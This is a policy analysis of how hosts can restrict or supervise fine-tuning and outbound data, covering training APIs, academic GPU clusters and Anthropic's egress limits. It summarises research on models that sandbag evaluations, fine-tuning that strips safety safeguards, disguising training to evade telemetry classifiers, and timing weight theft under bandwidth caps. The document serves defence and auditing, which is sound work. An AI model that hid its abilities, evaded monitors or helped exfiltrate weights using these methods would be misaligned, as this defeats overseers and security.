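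The server therefore never has to run the user's Python code, which makes it much easier to protect than NDIF's. But the operator doesn't learn what the user is training for, because the server receives tokens and a list of numbers, while the formula that produced the numbers stays on the user's computer. A log of the tokens and numbers would still be a complete record of the training data the server used and, with the run's other settings, would be enough to repeat the run.

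Fireworks AI handles custom losses in the same way, with the function on the user's machine and the model on Fireworks' GPUs. Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient* describes an early Tinker feature that instead turns the loss function into a graph of operations and runs it on the server, where the server supports it. The function may use only PyTorch and Python's mathematics library, and it can't branch on the values it computes. These limits restore the advantage that NNsight lost when it moved from graphs to code. According to the documentation, the client software checks that the function meets these limits. The user controls that software, so an operator should make the server repeat the check.

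### Who keeps the adapter

Tinker runs training on its own machines but lets users download the resulting weights. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to export an adapter, download it through temporary links, merge it into the base model and publish the result on Hugging Face. This is a selling point for a company that hosts open models, but an operator who wants trained weights to stay on the host would have to turn those features off.

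| Service | What users can train | Where a custom loss runs | What users can do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | Adapters | The user's machine, or the server for some graphs | Download it or use it on the service |
| Baseten | Adapters | In PyTorch, which users install with the client | Download it or use it on the service |
| Fireworks AI | Adapters or all the weights | The user's machine | Deploy it on the service |

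Fireworks AI is the exception in allowing full-parameter training. According to its *Own your intelligence*, the company offers adapter training on shared machines but full-parameter training only on machines dedicated to one customer. This protects other users without banning updates. Full-parameter training also produces much bigger files than adapter training, about 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters, according to Fireworks AI's *Saving and Loading*. An egress cap might block a file that size.

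### Why auditors need to train

Outside auditors have strong reasons to object to a complete ban on fine-tuning. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager (2023) argued that ordinary interfaces to proprietary models give outside researchers too little access. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor who can only send prompts sees only how the model responds to them. If the model fails at a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not show it. Brief fine-tuning can help the auditor determine which is true. Casper and colleagues also pointed out that auditors do not need to receive the weights for this, because a suitable interface can run the training for them. Tinker later showed that such an interface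 is practical, at least for adapters.

Evidence from 2025 supports these interfaces. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in tests, and asked another team to identify those models, which it could not do reliably. Prompts often failed to bring out the hidden abilities, but training consistently revealed them, even with a single correct demonstration of the task.

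Training a model to test what it already knew may instead teach it something new. Taylor and colleagues found that training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. But the higher score still helps show how dangerous a model could become, whether training revealed the skill or taught it. It is also hard to believe that one demonstration teaches a whole skill from nothing.

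Auditors also want to know whether safeguards survive further training. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Zora Che and colleagues (2025) tested methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and found that fine-tuning could undo the best of them within 16 steps. An auditor limited to prompts could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Che and colleagues also found that the success of attacks that alter the model gave a conservative estimate of how well new prompt attacks would work, so their results matter even for a model whose weights never leave the company.

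In September 2026, leading laboratories pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. How much they can find out depends on their access terms. They would need the right to train the model, enough computing time to do it properly, and permission to publish what they find. An evaluator with only the equivalent of Tinker's Project Sampler role couldn't have run either of the 2025 studies.

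### Training under supervision

The objection to the auditors' argument is that the fine-tuning they use to test a model can also be used to attack it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. If an operator let everyone train, some users would therefore weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

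The operator also can't separate auditors from attackers by limiting the amount of training, since a few steps are enough for both. It has to control who trains and what happens to the adapter afterwards. A reasonable compromise is to approve each run in advance, log it, keep the adapter on the host and delete it after a fixed time. Interfaces like Tinker already have most of the features needed for this, but the operator would have to change several settings because they are designed for customers who own what they train.

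When approving a training run, the auditor would specify the model, the data, the number of steps and the people who may use the result. The server can enforce the number of steps by counting optimiser calls. Reviewing the data is less reliable, because harmful training can't always be recognised one example at a time. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues trained GPT-4 on data in which every example looked harmless on its own, and the resulting model followed harmful instructions 99 percent of the time. The defender can address this by treating every tuned model as if it had no safeguards and restricting its use to the people named in the approval.

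**Logging.** Tinker's existing logs would cover part of what an audit needs. Thinking Machines' *RestClient* describes an audit log of events involving checkpoints, projects, teams and organisations, and a separate timeline of each session's training and sampling requests. The audit log arrives one day at a time, and *tinker_cookbook.scripts.save_audit_log* provides a program to archive it permanently. The host should also keep the training data and the numbers from any custom loss. Auditors may dislike this, because a laboratory that can read their tests can prepare its next model for them. A third party could hold the detailed log until the auditors publish.

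The server would keep adapters on the host and block attempts to export or publish them. It should also limit how much text anyone can generate with them, to prevent distillation.

**Expiry.** Tinker deletes a checkpoint automatically only if the user sets an expiry date, which can be from one hour to ten years away. The checkpoint's owner can remove that date at any time, and a copy can have a different date or none. If an organisation turns on backups, its members can restore deleted checkpoints. To make sure the weights are deleted, the operator would need to set the date instead of the user, apply it to every copy and delete the backups.

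Deleting adapters makes an audit harder for others to check, but if training started from a chosen random seed, someone with the seed, the data and the settings could repeat the run and get nearly the same adapter. Repeating the run would need a new approval, which seems reasonable for a tool that removes a model's safeguards.

OpenAI's *Checkpoints* describes a list of permissions that controls access to each fine-tuned checkpoint. An organisation's owners can inspect the list with an administrator's key.

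An outsider with a test account can check some of these rules directly by trying the forbidden calls and requesting an adapter after its expiry date. To check whether other accounts have wider permissions or whether deleted adapters remain in backups, the outsider would need to see the operator's settings and storage records.

This supervision is probably excessive for a cluster that hosts only open-weight models. ModelScope's training service accepts code written for Tinker's client, so if one host turns a user away, they can take the same script to another.

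## Job checks, storage limits and usage monitoring on academic GPU clusters

Tinker's users can make only the calls that the service offers, so an operator can stop training by refusing one of them. On most academic clusters, by contrast, a researcher requests some GPUs, gets them for a few hours or days, and runs whatever program she likes. An operator who wants to ban fine-tuning there has to do it mainly through job orchestration, the software that admits, places, limits and stops jobs.

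The National Research Platform (NRP) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) both run shared GPU clusters for researchers. *The National Research Platform* (Weitzel, Graves and colleagues, 2025) describes NRP as a single cluster with more than 1,400 GPUs in over 420 machines at more than 70 sites. NRP uses Kubernetes, an open-source orchestration system. CAIS, a non-profit, lends GPUs to researchers working on machine learning safety. Its cluster uses Slurm, which is common on university supercomputers. *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* lists 256 A100 GPUs, while CAIS's overview page, *CAIS Compute Cluster*, lists 80.

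### What the rules restrict

The National Research Platform (NRP) offers GPU jobs and a managed model endpoint, a web address where programs can send prompts and receive the model's answers. According to NRP's *NRP-Managed LLMs*, the endpoint serves a changing selection of open-weight models. Users never run code beside the model or receive gradients, so they can't fine-tune it, but they also can't do interpretability research on it. Anyone who needs more access can load a model in a GPU job. UW–Madison's guide for its researchers, *National Research Platform (NRP)*, lists training and fine-tuning among the uses of these jobs.

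The National Research Platform's *Fair Use Policy* limits how many requests a user may have open on the endpoint at once, from 2 to 16 depending on the model. NRP does not yet enforce these limits automatically, and according to UW–Madison's guide, there is no published daily cap on tokens. If each of 16 requests produced 50 tokens a second, one user could collect a billion tokens in about two weeks, so the limit would do little to prevent distillation. This weakness hardly matters for open models.

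For GPU jobs, the National Research Platform's *Cluster Policies* and the usage rules of the Center for AI Safety cover resources, projects and idle use:

| | NRP GPU jobs | CAIS cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Researchers and educators at participating institutions | Approved projects on machine-learning safety |
| GPUs | Two per interactive session; A100s only on request | No fixed limit for approved projects, but large jobs wait longer |
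| Run time | 6 hours for interactive sessions; 2 weeks for deployments | 48 hours per job |
| Idle use | Each user may have at most four jobs that miss targets such as 40 percent GPU use | Requesting too many GPUs lowers a group's priority |
| Storage | NRP may delete volumes that nobody has opened for 6 months | 500 GB per user by default |
| Fine-tuning | No specific rule | No specific rule |

NRP's rules are mostly meant to prevent waste. Weitzel and colleagues report that average GPU utilisation was 21.49 percent before NRP introduced reservations for its A100s and 31.37 percent afterwards. If anything, the 40 percent target favours fine-tuning, because a training loop keeps a GPU busy, while an interpretability researcher who stops to look at activations leaves it idle.

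A few rules could restrict fine-tuning indirectly. The National Research Platform's (NRP) draft *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users from violating the terms of any software or data they bring in, which would presumably cover a model licence that restricts fine-tuning. It also forbids circumventing NRP's controls, so evading a technical ban on fine-tuning would already break the rules if NRP introduced one. CAIS excludes work that improves a model's general capabilities, so its users can't fine-tune a model just to score better on ordinary tasks. They can propose fine-tuning it to resist attacks, even though the two jobs could run nearly the same code.

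Fine-tuning is a normal use of clusters like these. CAIS's documentation includes a sample training job, and NYU's *Fine tune LLMs on HPC* is a tutorial for users of the university's cluster. NDIF runs on DeltaAI, and NCSA's advice for DeltaAI users, *Good Cluster Citizenship*, covers login nodes, file systems and support requests. An operator that wanted to ban fine-tuning would have to add most of the controls itself.

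### A job from submission to deletion

CAIS could start enforcing the ban before users submit any jobs. It approves each project in advance and asks for a progress report at reviews around February, June and October. It could also ask whether the project will train a model, and which one. This relies on honest answers, but users would have a reason to give them, because CAIS suspends people who use the cluster for anything outside their approved project.

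Kubernetes can check a job request before starting the job. Red Hat's *Running Training Operator-based distributed training workloads* describes PyTorchJob, a job type for training, and an admission check could refuse every job of that type. But a user can run the same program as an ordinary job, so the check only catches users who declare that they are training. Kueue, a queueing system for Kubernetes, doesn't detect training either. Alauda's *Fine-Tuning with Kubeflow Trainer v2* explains that Kueue holds a job until there is enough quota for the GPUs and other resources requested, whatever the job computes.

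To rely on more than a job's declared type, the operator has to control the program it runs. A container image packages a program with the libraries it needs, and a cluster can refuse to start any image that isn't on an allowlist, using digital signatures to confirm that an image is the approved one. This would be a big change for NRP, where users manage their own images, and for CAIS, where they install their own packages. The operator would have to control the program as well as the libraries, because an image that contains PyTorch and accepts a user's script can still train a model. Allowing only an image that runs the operator's own attribution-patching program would prevent this, but it would limit researchers to a fixed set of operations, a restriction that would make NDIF much less useful.

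The job then loads a model. CAIS's administrators maintain a shared cache of popular models, add others on request, and remove any that nobody has used for 60 days. If such a cache is read-only, users cannot alter the shared files. They can still fine-tune a model, because each job copies the weights into its own GPU memory and can change them there.

Limits on GPUs and run time prevent large training runs but not small ones. One A100 can train an adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters, since the weights take up only 16 GB of the GPU's 80 GB of memory. Training needs at most about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a million tokens would take at most about 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly a third of the A100's rated speed, the run would finish within about eight minutes. NRP allows 6 hours for an interactive session and CAIS allows 48 hours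 for a job, and cutting these limits to less than eight minutes would prevent most research too.

An operator could also forbid persistent checkpoints. Containers on NRP lose their files when they stop, unless the user attaches a persistent volume. The operator could make those volumes read-only and provide a small separate space for results. A long training run would then lose its progress whenever it reached the time limit. But a short run needs no checkpoint, because the user can train an adapter and experiment with it in the same job. The rule would also hurt long interpretability jobs, which need to save partial results before they reach the time limit.

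The operator's last chance to catch an adapter is when the user downloads it. The published rules of NRP and CAIS don't include a review of exported files, but All of Us, a US government programme that collects health data for research, has one for large files. Under its *Egress Alert Policy*, unusually large data transfers out of a workspace trigger an alert. Its *Large Download Requests* explains that researchers can get a temporary exemption by describing the file and confirming that it contains no data about individual participants. All of Us denies any request for such data. A GPU cluster could do the same for trained weights, but its reviewers would find an unlabelled array of numbers harder to identify than patient records, which are usually easy to recognise.

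Finally, NRP deletes deployments after two weeks, following three warnings, but keeps whatever they stored in persistent volumes. To enforce a ban, it would have to delete each job's working files when the job ended and keep the logs. NRP's users already agree to logging, but NRP may share the logs only with cooperating organisations, for purposes such as administration and security. An outside auditor would therefore need an agreement to see them. An outsider with only an account could test the admission check by submitting a harmless training job on a toy model and seeing whether the cluster refuses it. This would not show what other users are doing.

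### Storage quotas, egress caps and the size of an adapter

CAIS's 500 GB storage quota limits how much a user can keep on the cluster at one time, but not how much they can download in total. A user could save 400 GB, download it, delete it and do the same again the next day. An egress cap limits the total amount transferred out. Redivis' *Advanced*, a configuration guide for a platform that hosts research data, describes a cap of 100 GB per user over 30 days, which Redivis set to control its cloud costs. Deleting files after downloading them would not restore any of that allowance.

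Neither limit is anywhere near small enough to stop an adapter. Take a model with 80 layers that represents each token by 8,192 values, like Llama 3.1 70B. Each layer contains a query projection, a weight matrix that turns those 8,192 values into another 8,192, and a value projection, which turns them into 1,024. (Both are part of attention, the mechanism that lets the model combine information from different tokens.) For these two matrices, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 needs the following parameters in each layer:

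- Query projection: 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144
- Value projection: 16 × (8,192 + 1,024) = 147,456

The adapter has 409,600 parameters per layer, or 32.8 million across all 80 layers. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 65.5 MB. Under a cap like Redivis's, a user could download about 1,500 adapters of this size a month.

Interpretability researchers routinely save activations. One token's activation at one layer takes 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, so the activations for 4,000 tokens, perhaps six pages of text, take 65.5 MB at one layer, the same as the adapter. If a researcher saves all 80 layers, 50 tokens, or a couple of sentences, take the same space. A size cap high enough for ordinary research output would therefore also allow the adapter.

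Lowering the cap doesn't help much. A rank-1 adapter on the same matrices takes up 4.1 MB, the same space as the activations for 250 tokens at one layer, and Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one was sometimes sufficient. Other adapters are larger. NVIDIA's documentation for its own tools gives a typical range of about 100 to 500 MB, but even 500 MB is only enough for the activations of about 30,500 tokens at one layer.

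Size caps work only if forbidden files are larger than permitted ones, which is true of whole models but not of adapters. The remedy is to restrict the kinds of results that users can export. If the cluster exports only scores, charts and summary tables that its own software produces, users have no ordinary way to export an adapter. They also can't export raw activations, so they would have to finish their analysis on the cluster. An operator of open models might still consider this restriction, because anyone who takes an adapter off the cluster can use it with a downloaded copy of the model.

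### Telling training from inference

An operator that can't recognise training from files might recognise it from the cluster's usage records:

- **Memory.** In full fine-tuning, memory use is high and climbs to a plateau early in the run.
- **Power.** The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, while the optimiser update mostly moves data and draws less power. Power use therefore tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm.
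- **Network traffic.** GPUs that train a model together exchange data at every step. NRP already records network flows, which could reveal these exchanges between machines but not between GPUs inside one machine.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was an early public test of this idea. It provided records of 3,430 labelled jobs from a cluster at MIT. The task was to identify which of 26 neural-network designs a job was running from about 60 seconds of GPU readings. Seven sensors covered utilisation, memory, temperature and power. Tang and colleagues trained their own classifiers on 80 percent of the data and tested them on the rest. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It identified 93.02 percent of samples from the middle of jobs, using 28 numbers that summarised how the seven readings varied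 and moved together. No classifier exceeded 83.17 percent on samples from the first minute, possibly because different jobs load and prepare their data in similar ways.

All the labelled jobs were training runs, so the challenge didn't test whether a classifier can tell training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU and read nine of the GPUs' built-in counters once a second. Their random forest correctly classified 98.2 percent of 30-second samples as training or not, and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the non-training samples.

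The changes over time were important to this result. Rahman and Tajdari also tried a static measure, the number of arithmetic operations per byte of data moved. About 35 percent of the set-ups that involved no training (101 of 286) fell within the range typical of training. A monitor that used only this measure would flag a lot of ordinary inference.

The classifier depends on counter readings that haven't been falsified. This is a reasonable assumption when an operator monitors its users, who normally don't control the software that reports the readings, but a poor one when an outsider monitors the operator. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 GPU. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier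 separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even though the tests used language models that were not in its training data. An outside inspector could use its own probe but would need physical access to the machines, and the study covered only one GPU.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explored measurements for cases where neither the GPU nor its host machine can be trusted. Delays in test computations and memory access revealed patterns of GPU use, which are useful but far from enough to identify fine-tuning.

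### Small adapter runs

Training an adapter on a single GPU is hard to detect because it weakens all these signs at once. It adds little to memory use and involves no data exchange between GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimiser update was the clearest sign of training, but an adapter's update is very short. The 65.5 MB adapter has about 1/2,000 as many parameters as the model it modifies.

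Both teams also tried to disguise training. The hardest disguise for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to detect was adapter training mixed with a lot of inference, which they designed using knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. When they left this disguise out of the classifier's training data, it detected only 42.6 percent of the samples. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training on several GPUs in the same kind of test. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected 48 to 88 percent of adapter training with a similar disguise.

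Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier relied on features of the whole five-second recording, and the optimiser update took up only about 1 percent of a disguised run. Their remedy was to look for the brief dip in power during the update:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current ÷ median current)

If the median current is 100 units and the lowest average is 32, the dip depth is 0.68, about the median for disguised adapter training. Steady inference has a dip depth near zero. The added rule relabels a recording as training if the dip depth exceeds a threshold, 0.32 for this classifier, and more than half of the signal's power during the dip is below 10 kHz. The frequency condition excludes idle GPUs. With this rule, the classifier detected at least 98 percent of the disguised runs.

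That figure is probably optimistic, since Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this particular disguise. But in the cases they measured, disguised training ran 28 to 69 percent slower than ordinary full fine-tuning.

On research clusters, a classifier that learned to associate backward passes with training might also flag gradient-based interpretability, which neither study included among its non-training workloads. A detector that looks specifically for the optimiser update should do better, but this still needs testing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their computations grow more alike.

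### What false alarms cost

When most users follow the rules, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 jobs break a fine-tuning ban, and a classifier does as well on whole jobs as Rahman and Tajdari's did on 30-second samples, where it detected 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else. It would flag 99 of the forbidden jobs and 303 of the permitted ones, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false.

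Automatically stopping every flagged job would mostly affect people who had done nothing wrong. At CAIS, a researcher could lose almost 48 hours of computation and might avoid gradient-based methods afterwards, which would defeat the purpose of allowing interpretability research.

NRP had a similar problem with people mining cryptocurrency on its machines. Weitzel and colleagues first relied on alerts about overloaded machines, but legitimate work often triggered them. They switched to Falco, an open-source tool that records the commands running in each container. This works better for mining than it would for fine-tuning, because mining software is often recognisable by name, while fine-tuning and interpretability work can both appear as a Python script that uses PyTorch. Size alerts also have trouble distinguishing misuse from legitimate work. On the All of Us platform, a large query result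 or notebook can trigger one even when the researcher downloads nothing.

An operator should respond to an alarm by having someone read the job's script and compare it with the approved project. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier produces a probability, so the operator can choose how high it must be before someone reviews the job. A higher threshold would flag fewer legitimate jobs but miss more training, especially short adapter runs.

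## Anthropic's limits on outbound data

Unlike most academic clusters, Anthropic hosts models whose weights are secret, and it limits outbound data to make them harder to steal.

### Large weights and small outputs

The weights of a large model take up a terabyte (TB, or 1,000 GB) or more, so an intruder needs much longer to copy them off a server than to copy a password or a folder of emails. The text the model writes for customers is also small by comparison. Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed limiting the total data that a company's inference servers can upload, setting the limit high enough for the model's answers but too low for its weights. This could protect the weights even if an intruder controlled every server behind the limit, as long as the intruder didn't also control the equipment that enforces it. Greenblatt didn't claim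 the idea was new, but he tried to work out when it would succeed.

In the best case, a model outputs less data over its whole working life than its weights contain. Greenblatt thought this was possible for a company's most capable model. If the company expected to use far more computation to run the model than to train it, it would usually do better to train a stronger model. He therefore expected the model to process at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, efficient training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so the number of tokens depends on the size of the model. Most tokens in use are also part of users' prompts, which enter the data centre and don't need to leave it. He concluded that total output would probably exceed the size of the weights by a few orders of magnitude at most, and might be smaller than the weights.

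His worked example was GPT-6, as he imagined it in 2024. He assumed that GPT-4's weights take up 1 TB when compressed and that each generation is ten times larger, which gives 100 TB for GPT-6. He then supposed that the model writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in all. How this compares with the weights depends on how much space each token takes:

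| Space per token | Total output | Compared with 100 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, without compression | 1,600 TB | 16 times as large |
| 1 bit | 100 TB | The same size |
| 0.1 bit | 10 TB | One tenth |

Greenblatt used 0.1 bit, which he called optimistic. In an experiment published with the proposal, Fabien Roger compressed a language model's answers to less than 1 bit per token, but the results suggested that 0.1 bit was unlikely without further measures. The middle row is therefore closest to what they had demonstrated, and it leaves no margin.

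Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, gave a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the data centre in person. He gave a 60 percent chance that limits and compression would be worth the effort even without that guarantee. He was less hopeful about smaller models, because companies often train them to be cheap to run and then use them to generate far more text than their size would suggest.

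### What Anthropic deployed

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model needed these protections and applied them as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. The first on its list of key changes is egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can flow out of the computing environments that hold the model's weights. Anthropic called these controls "preliminary" and "experimental", though it had copied many of the other measures from security-conscious organisations.

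The controls are meant to slow down any large transfer and to report unusual bandwidth use to security systems that can block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an intruder who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. It also raised the possibility of eventually moving the weights to airgapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. The work had an immediate benefit because Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems before it could set limits.

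By February 2026, Anthropic no longer described the controls as preliminary. In its risk report for that month, it put them first among ten notable controls and said they made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights "more time-consuming and detectable". This claim is more modest than the company's 2025 goal, which it didn't say it had reached. Anthropic had also changed the policy behind ASL-3. Earlier versions combined broad goals with lists of required controls, which the company came to consider too rigid. Version 3 keeps the name ASL-3 for the goals and the stronger protections that go with them.

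None of these documents gives the actual limit. This is understandable because the number would help an attacker plan. Without it, outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take, but an auditor with confidential access could. Anthropic reported in 2025 that outside auditors had reviewed an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also hires penetration testers to simulate attacks. To test the limit, an auditor could try to send a large file of random numbers out of the protected environment and record how much got through before the system blocked it.

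### How long a theft would take

Four quantities determine how long it takes to remove a model over the network:

t = S / (k × B × f)

S is the size of the weights and B is the cap, in data per day. The share of the traffic that an intruder can use unnoticed is f, and k is the factor by which the intruder can shrink the weights before sending them. S / k is therefore the amount of data to move, and B × f is the amount that can move each day. For a model of 1 TB behind a cap of 1 TB a day, the times are:

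| Share of traffic used (f) | Weights at full size (k = 1) | Weights shrunk tenfold (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| 10 percent | 10 days | 1 day |
| 1 percent | 100 days | 10 days |

Brown, Rivera and colleagues reported in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026) that thieves could compress weights far more than standard practice would suggest, although the main tests were on small models. An operator that sets its cap by assuming k = 1 therefore overestimates how much time it has.

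The extra time helps only if someone is looking for the theft. Brown and colleagues assumed a fixed probability p that the defender detects the intruder each day, so the chance of getting through t days undetected is (1 − p)ᵗ. If p is 2 percent, an intruder who needs 100 days has about a 13 percent chance of finishing, while one who needs 10 days has about an 82 percent chance. In practice p also depends on f, since an intruder who takes more of the traffic each day finishes sooner but is easier to notice.

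The operator can't change S much without changing the model, and k depends largely on the intruder's skill. It can reduce f by monitoring traffic closely and B by sending less data.

### Smaller outputs and lower caps

A cap has to leave room for customers' answers, so compressing the answers would let the operator lower the cap without affecting customers. Greenblatt proposed doing this by splitting the service between an inner data centre, which holds the valuable model and generates the answers, and an outer one, which handles customer traffic. Both hold a copy of a weaker model that the company could accept losing. The weaker model predicts each token of an answer, and the inner data centre sends only the data needed to correct those predictions.

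This method is called arithmetic coding. Sending a token takes about −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the weaker model gave it. A token with a probability of 90 percent takes about 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits. The customer receives exactly the text that the stronger model generated.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), measured how well language models can compress real chatbot conversations. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model reduced the text to 18 percent of its original size. Adding LoRA adapters trained on particular subjects, such as medicine or mathematics, lowered this to 9 percent. When they chose the adapter from the customer's prompt alone, the figure was 10 percent.

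In the example above, compressing the answers tenfold would let the operator lower the cap from 1 TB to 0.1 TB a day. An intruder who can shrink the weights tenfold and use 1 percent of the traffic would again need 100 days instead of 10. In general, compressing the answers by some factor offsets an intruder's compressing the weights by the same factor.

Rinberg and colleagues also tried methods that don't preserve the exact text. When they asked a model to rewrite its answers to mathematics and coding problems as briefly as possible, the answers compressed to about 3 percent of their original size. In a more extreme version, a small model drafts an answer and asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits leave the inner data centre. This corrected 23 to 72 percent of the small model's wrong answers on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. If it worked every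 time, an intruder using all the traffic would still need about 250 days to remove a 1 TB model. The team does not consider it ready for use. For now, an operator can reasonably plan on a tenfold reduction for chat, but should measure its own traffic before relying on that figure.

There are also simpler ways to reduce outbound data. A model often writes several drafts and picks the best, or reasons at length before it answers. Greenblatt suggested keeping the rejected drafts and most of the reasoning inside the data centre, where a monitoring system could still examine them.

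Other defences protect the weights. Brown and colleagues compared making the weights harder to compress, rearranging them regularly so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together, and adding a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. They preferred the watermark because it required few resources and was reasonably robust. But a watermark doesn't prevent theft, and it helps only if the owner gets to examine the copy, so it would be useful against someone who publishes or sells the model and much less useful against someone who runs it privately.

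### When a day's output is as large as the model

Rinberg and colleagues estimated that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about 1 TB in size. If this is right, an operator of that size can't cap uncompressed outbound data below 1 TB a day, and an attacker could extract the whole model in one day. This is a serious objection to relying on the cap alone.

The estimate is rough and probably too low. The team started with the 1 trillion tokens a day that pass through OpenRouter, which connects customers to many companies' models. They allowed 2 bytes per token, assumed that half the tokens were output, and guessed that OpenAI produces four times as much. They put the first step at 500 GB, but a trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is 2 TB, so their assumptions give about 4 TB a day. A commenter who started from Google's published figures suggested 1 to 10 TB of output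 per data centre per day and 1 to 10 TB for the weights. So for the largest providers, a day's output can be about as large as the model's weights.

However, a theft in one day requires f = 100 percent, so every customer would stop receiving answers for 24 hours and someone would notice. Another commenter made this point and added that the intruder's realistic share depends on how much spare room the cap leaves for busy periods. Suppose the cap is 1 TB a day and customers normally use 0.7 TB. An intruder could use the other 0.3 TB without interrupting anyone, and would need 3.3 days to take the full weights or 8 hours to take weights shrunk tenfold.

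So the operator should compare the amount of data leaving with the expected size of the logged answers and investigate any difference, rather than wait for customers to complain. It can also allow short bursts while enforcing a strict total over a longer period. An intruder might then hide data inside the answers, which the operator can look for by recomputing them. Since companies keep copies of a model in several data centres, the operator should calculate B for all the sites that a single intrusion could reach.

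Limiting outbound data is harder on research clusters, because interpretability researchers want activations as well as text. Saving every layer's activations from a 70-billion-parameter model for about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of one of Greenblatt's short books, produces 140 GB of data, as much as the model's weights. A daily cap high enough for one such study would therefore also allow the weights to leave in a day. A model that predicts text also can't compress activations the way it compresses text.

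Greenblatt's proposal includes a better arrangement for researchers, in which approved researchers would work in a middle zone next to the inner data centre. The operator would cap the data passing from the inner data centre to the middle zone, and separately cap the data leaving the middle zone for the outside world. The first cap could be fairly generous, because most research data never needs to leave the site. Someone might still move the weights into the middle zone, but Greenblatt noted in the comments that the operator owns the GPUs there and could limit their number. That would also make it harder to train with stolen weights.

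### Data centres owned by other companies

A cap on network traffic does not stop someone with physical access to the machines from taking data. Claude runs in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and outside critics have questioned whether Anthropic's commitments cover the people who work there.

ASL-3 is supposed to protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams. Anthropic excluded government programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights.

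The critics argued that an espionage team at one of the cloud companies, with a senior executive's support, could get unlimited physical access to machines running Claude and extract the weights. Since Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, the critics concluded that it was probably violating its own policy. They could see no other conclusion unless the cloud companies' staff counted as insiders, which they considered an unnatural reading of the word. They thought such a theft was unlikely, but they wanted the policy to mean what it appeared to mean.

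Anthropic staff replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, without exception. One of them first called the critics' scenario out of scope. He later explained that the sophisticated insiders he considered out of scope were people with authorised access to the weights, including any at partner companies. Partner employees who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation were in scope, and he believed Anthropic was well protected against them, although he didn't know every detail of how it had checked its partners' security. Another argument in the company's defence was that Amazon designed its server hardware to prevent its own staff from reading customers' data. The critics answered that people with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections.

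Anthropic's February 2026 risk report again defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process the weights, which blurs the distinction between access to the weights and access to the machines. Anthropic requires partners to apply equivalent security controls, and its published examples include access approvals, audit logs and protection against insiders. The examples don't include egress limits, though the list may not be complete. An outsider would need to see logs and test results from the partners to know whether the partners limit egress.

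### How much data leaves and where it goes

Volume caps are easy to confuse with destination filters, which control where data may go. A destination filter might allow a cluster to contact an approved software library and refuse every other connection. The two controls fail in different ways:

| | Volume cap | Destination filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Rapid removal of very large files | Connections to unapproved machines |
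| Lets through | Small files and short messages to anywhere | Any amount of data to an approved machine |
| Assumption that can fail | Whatever needs protection is large | All traffic passes through the filter, and approved machines don't pass data on |
| Remedy | Review exports by type as well as size | Refuse all connections by default, keep the list short and test it often |

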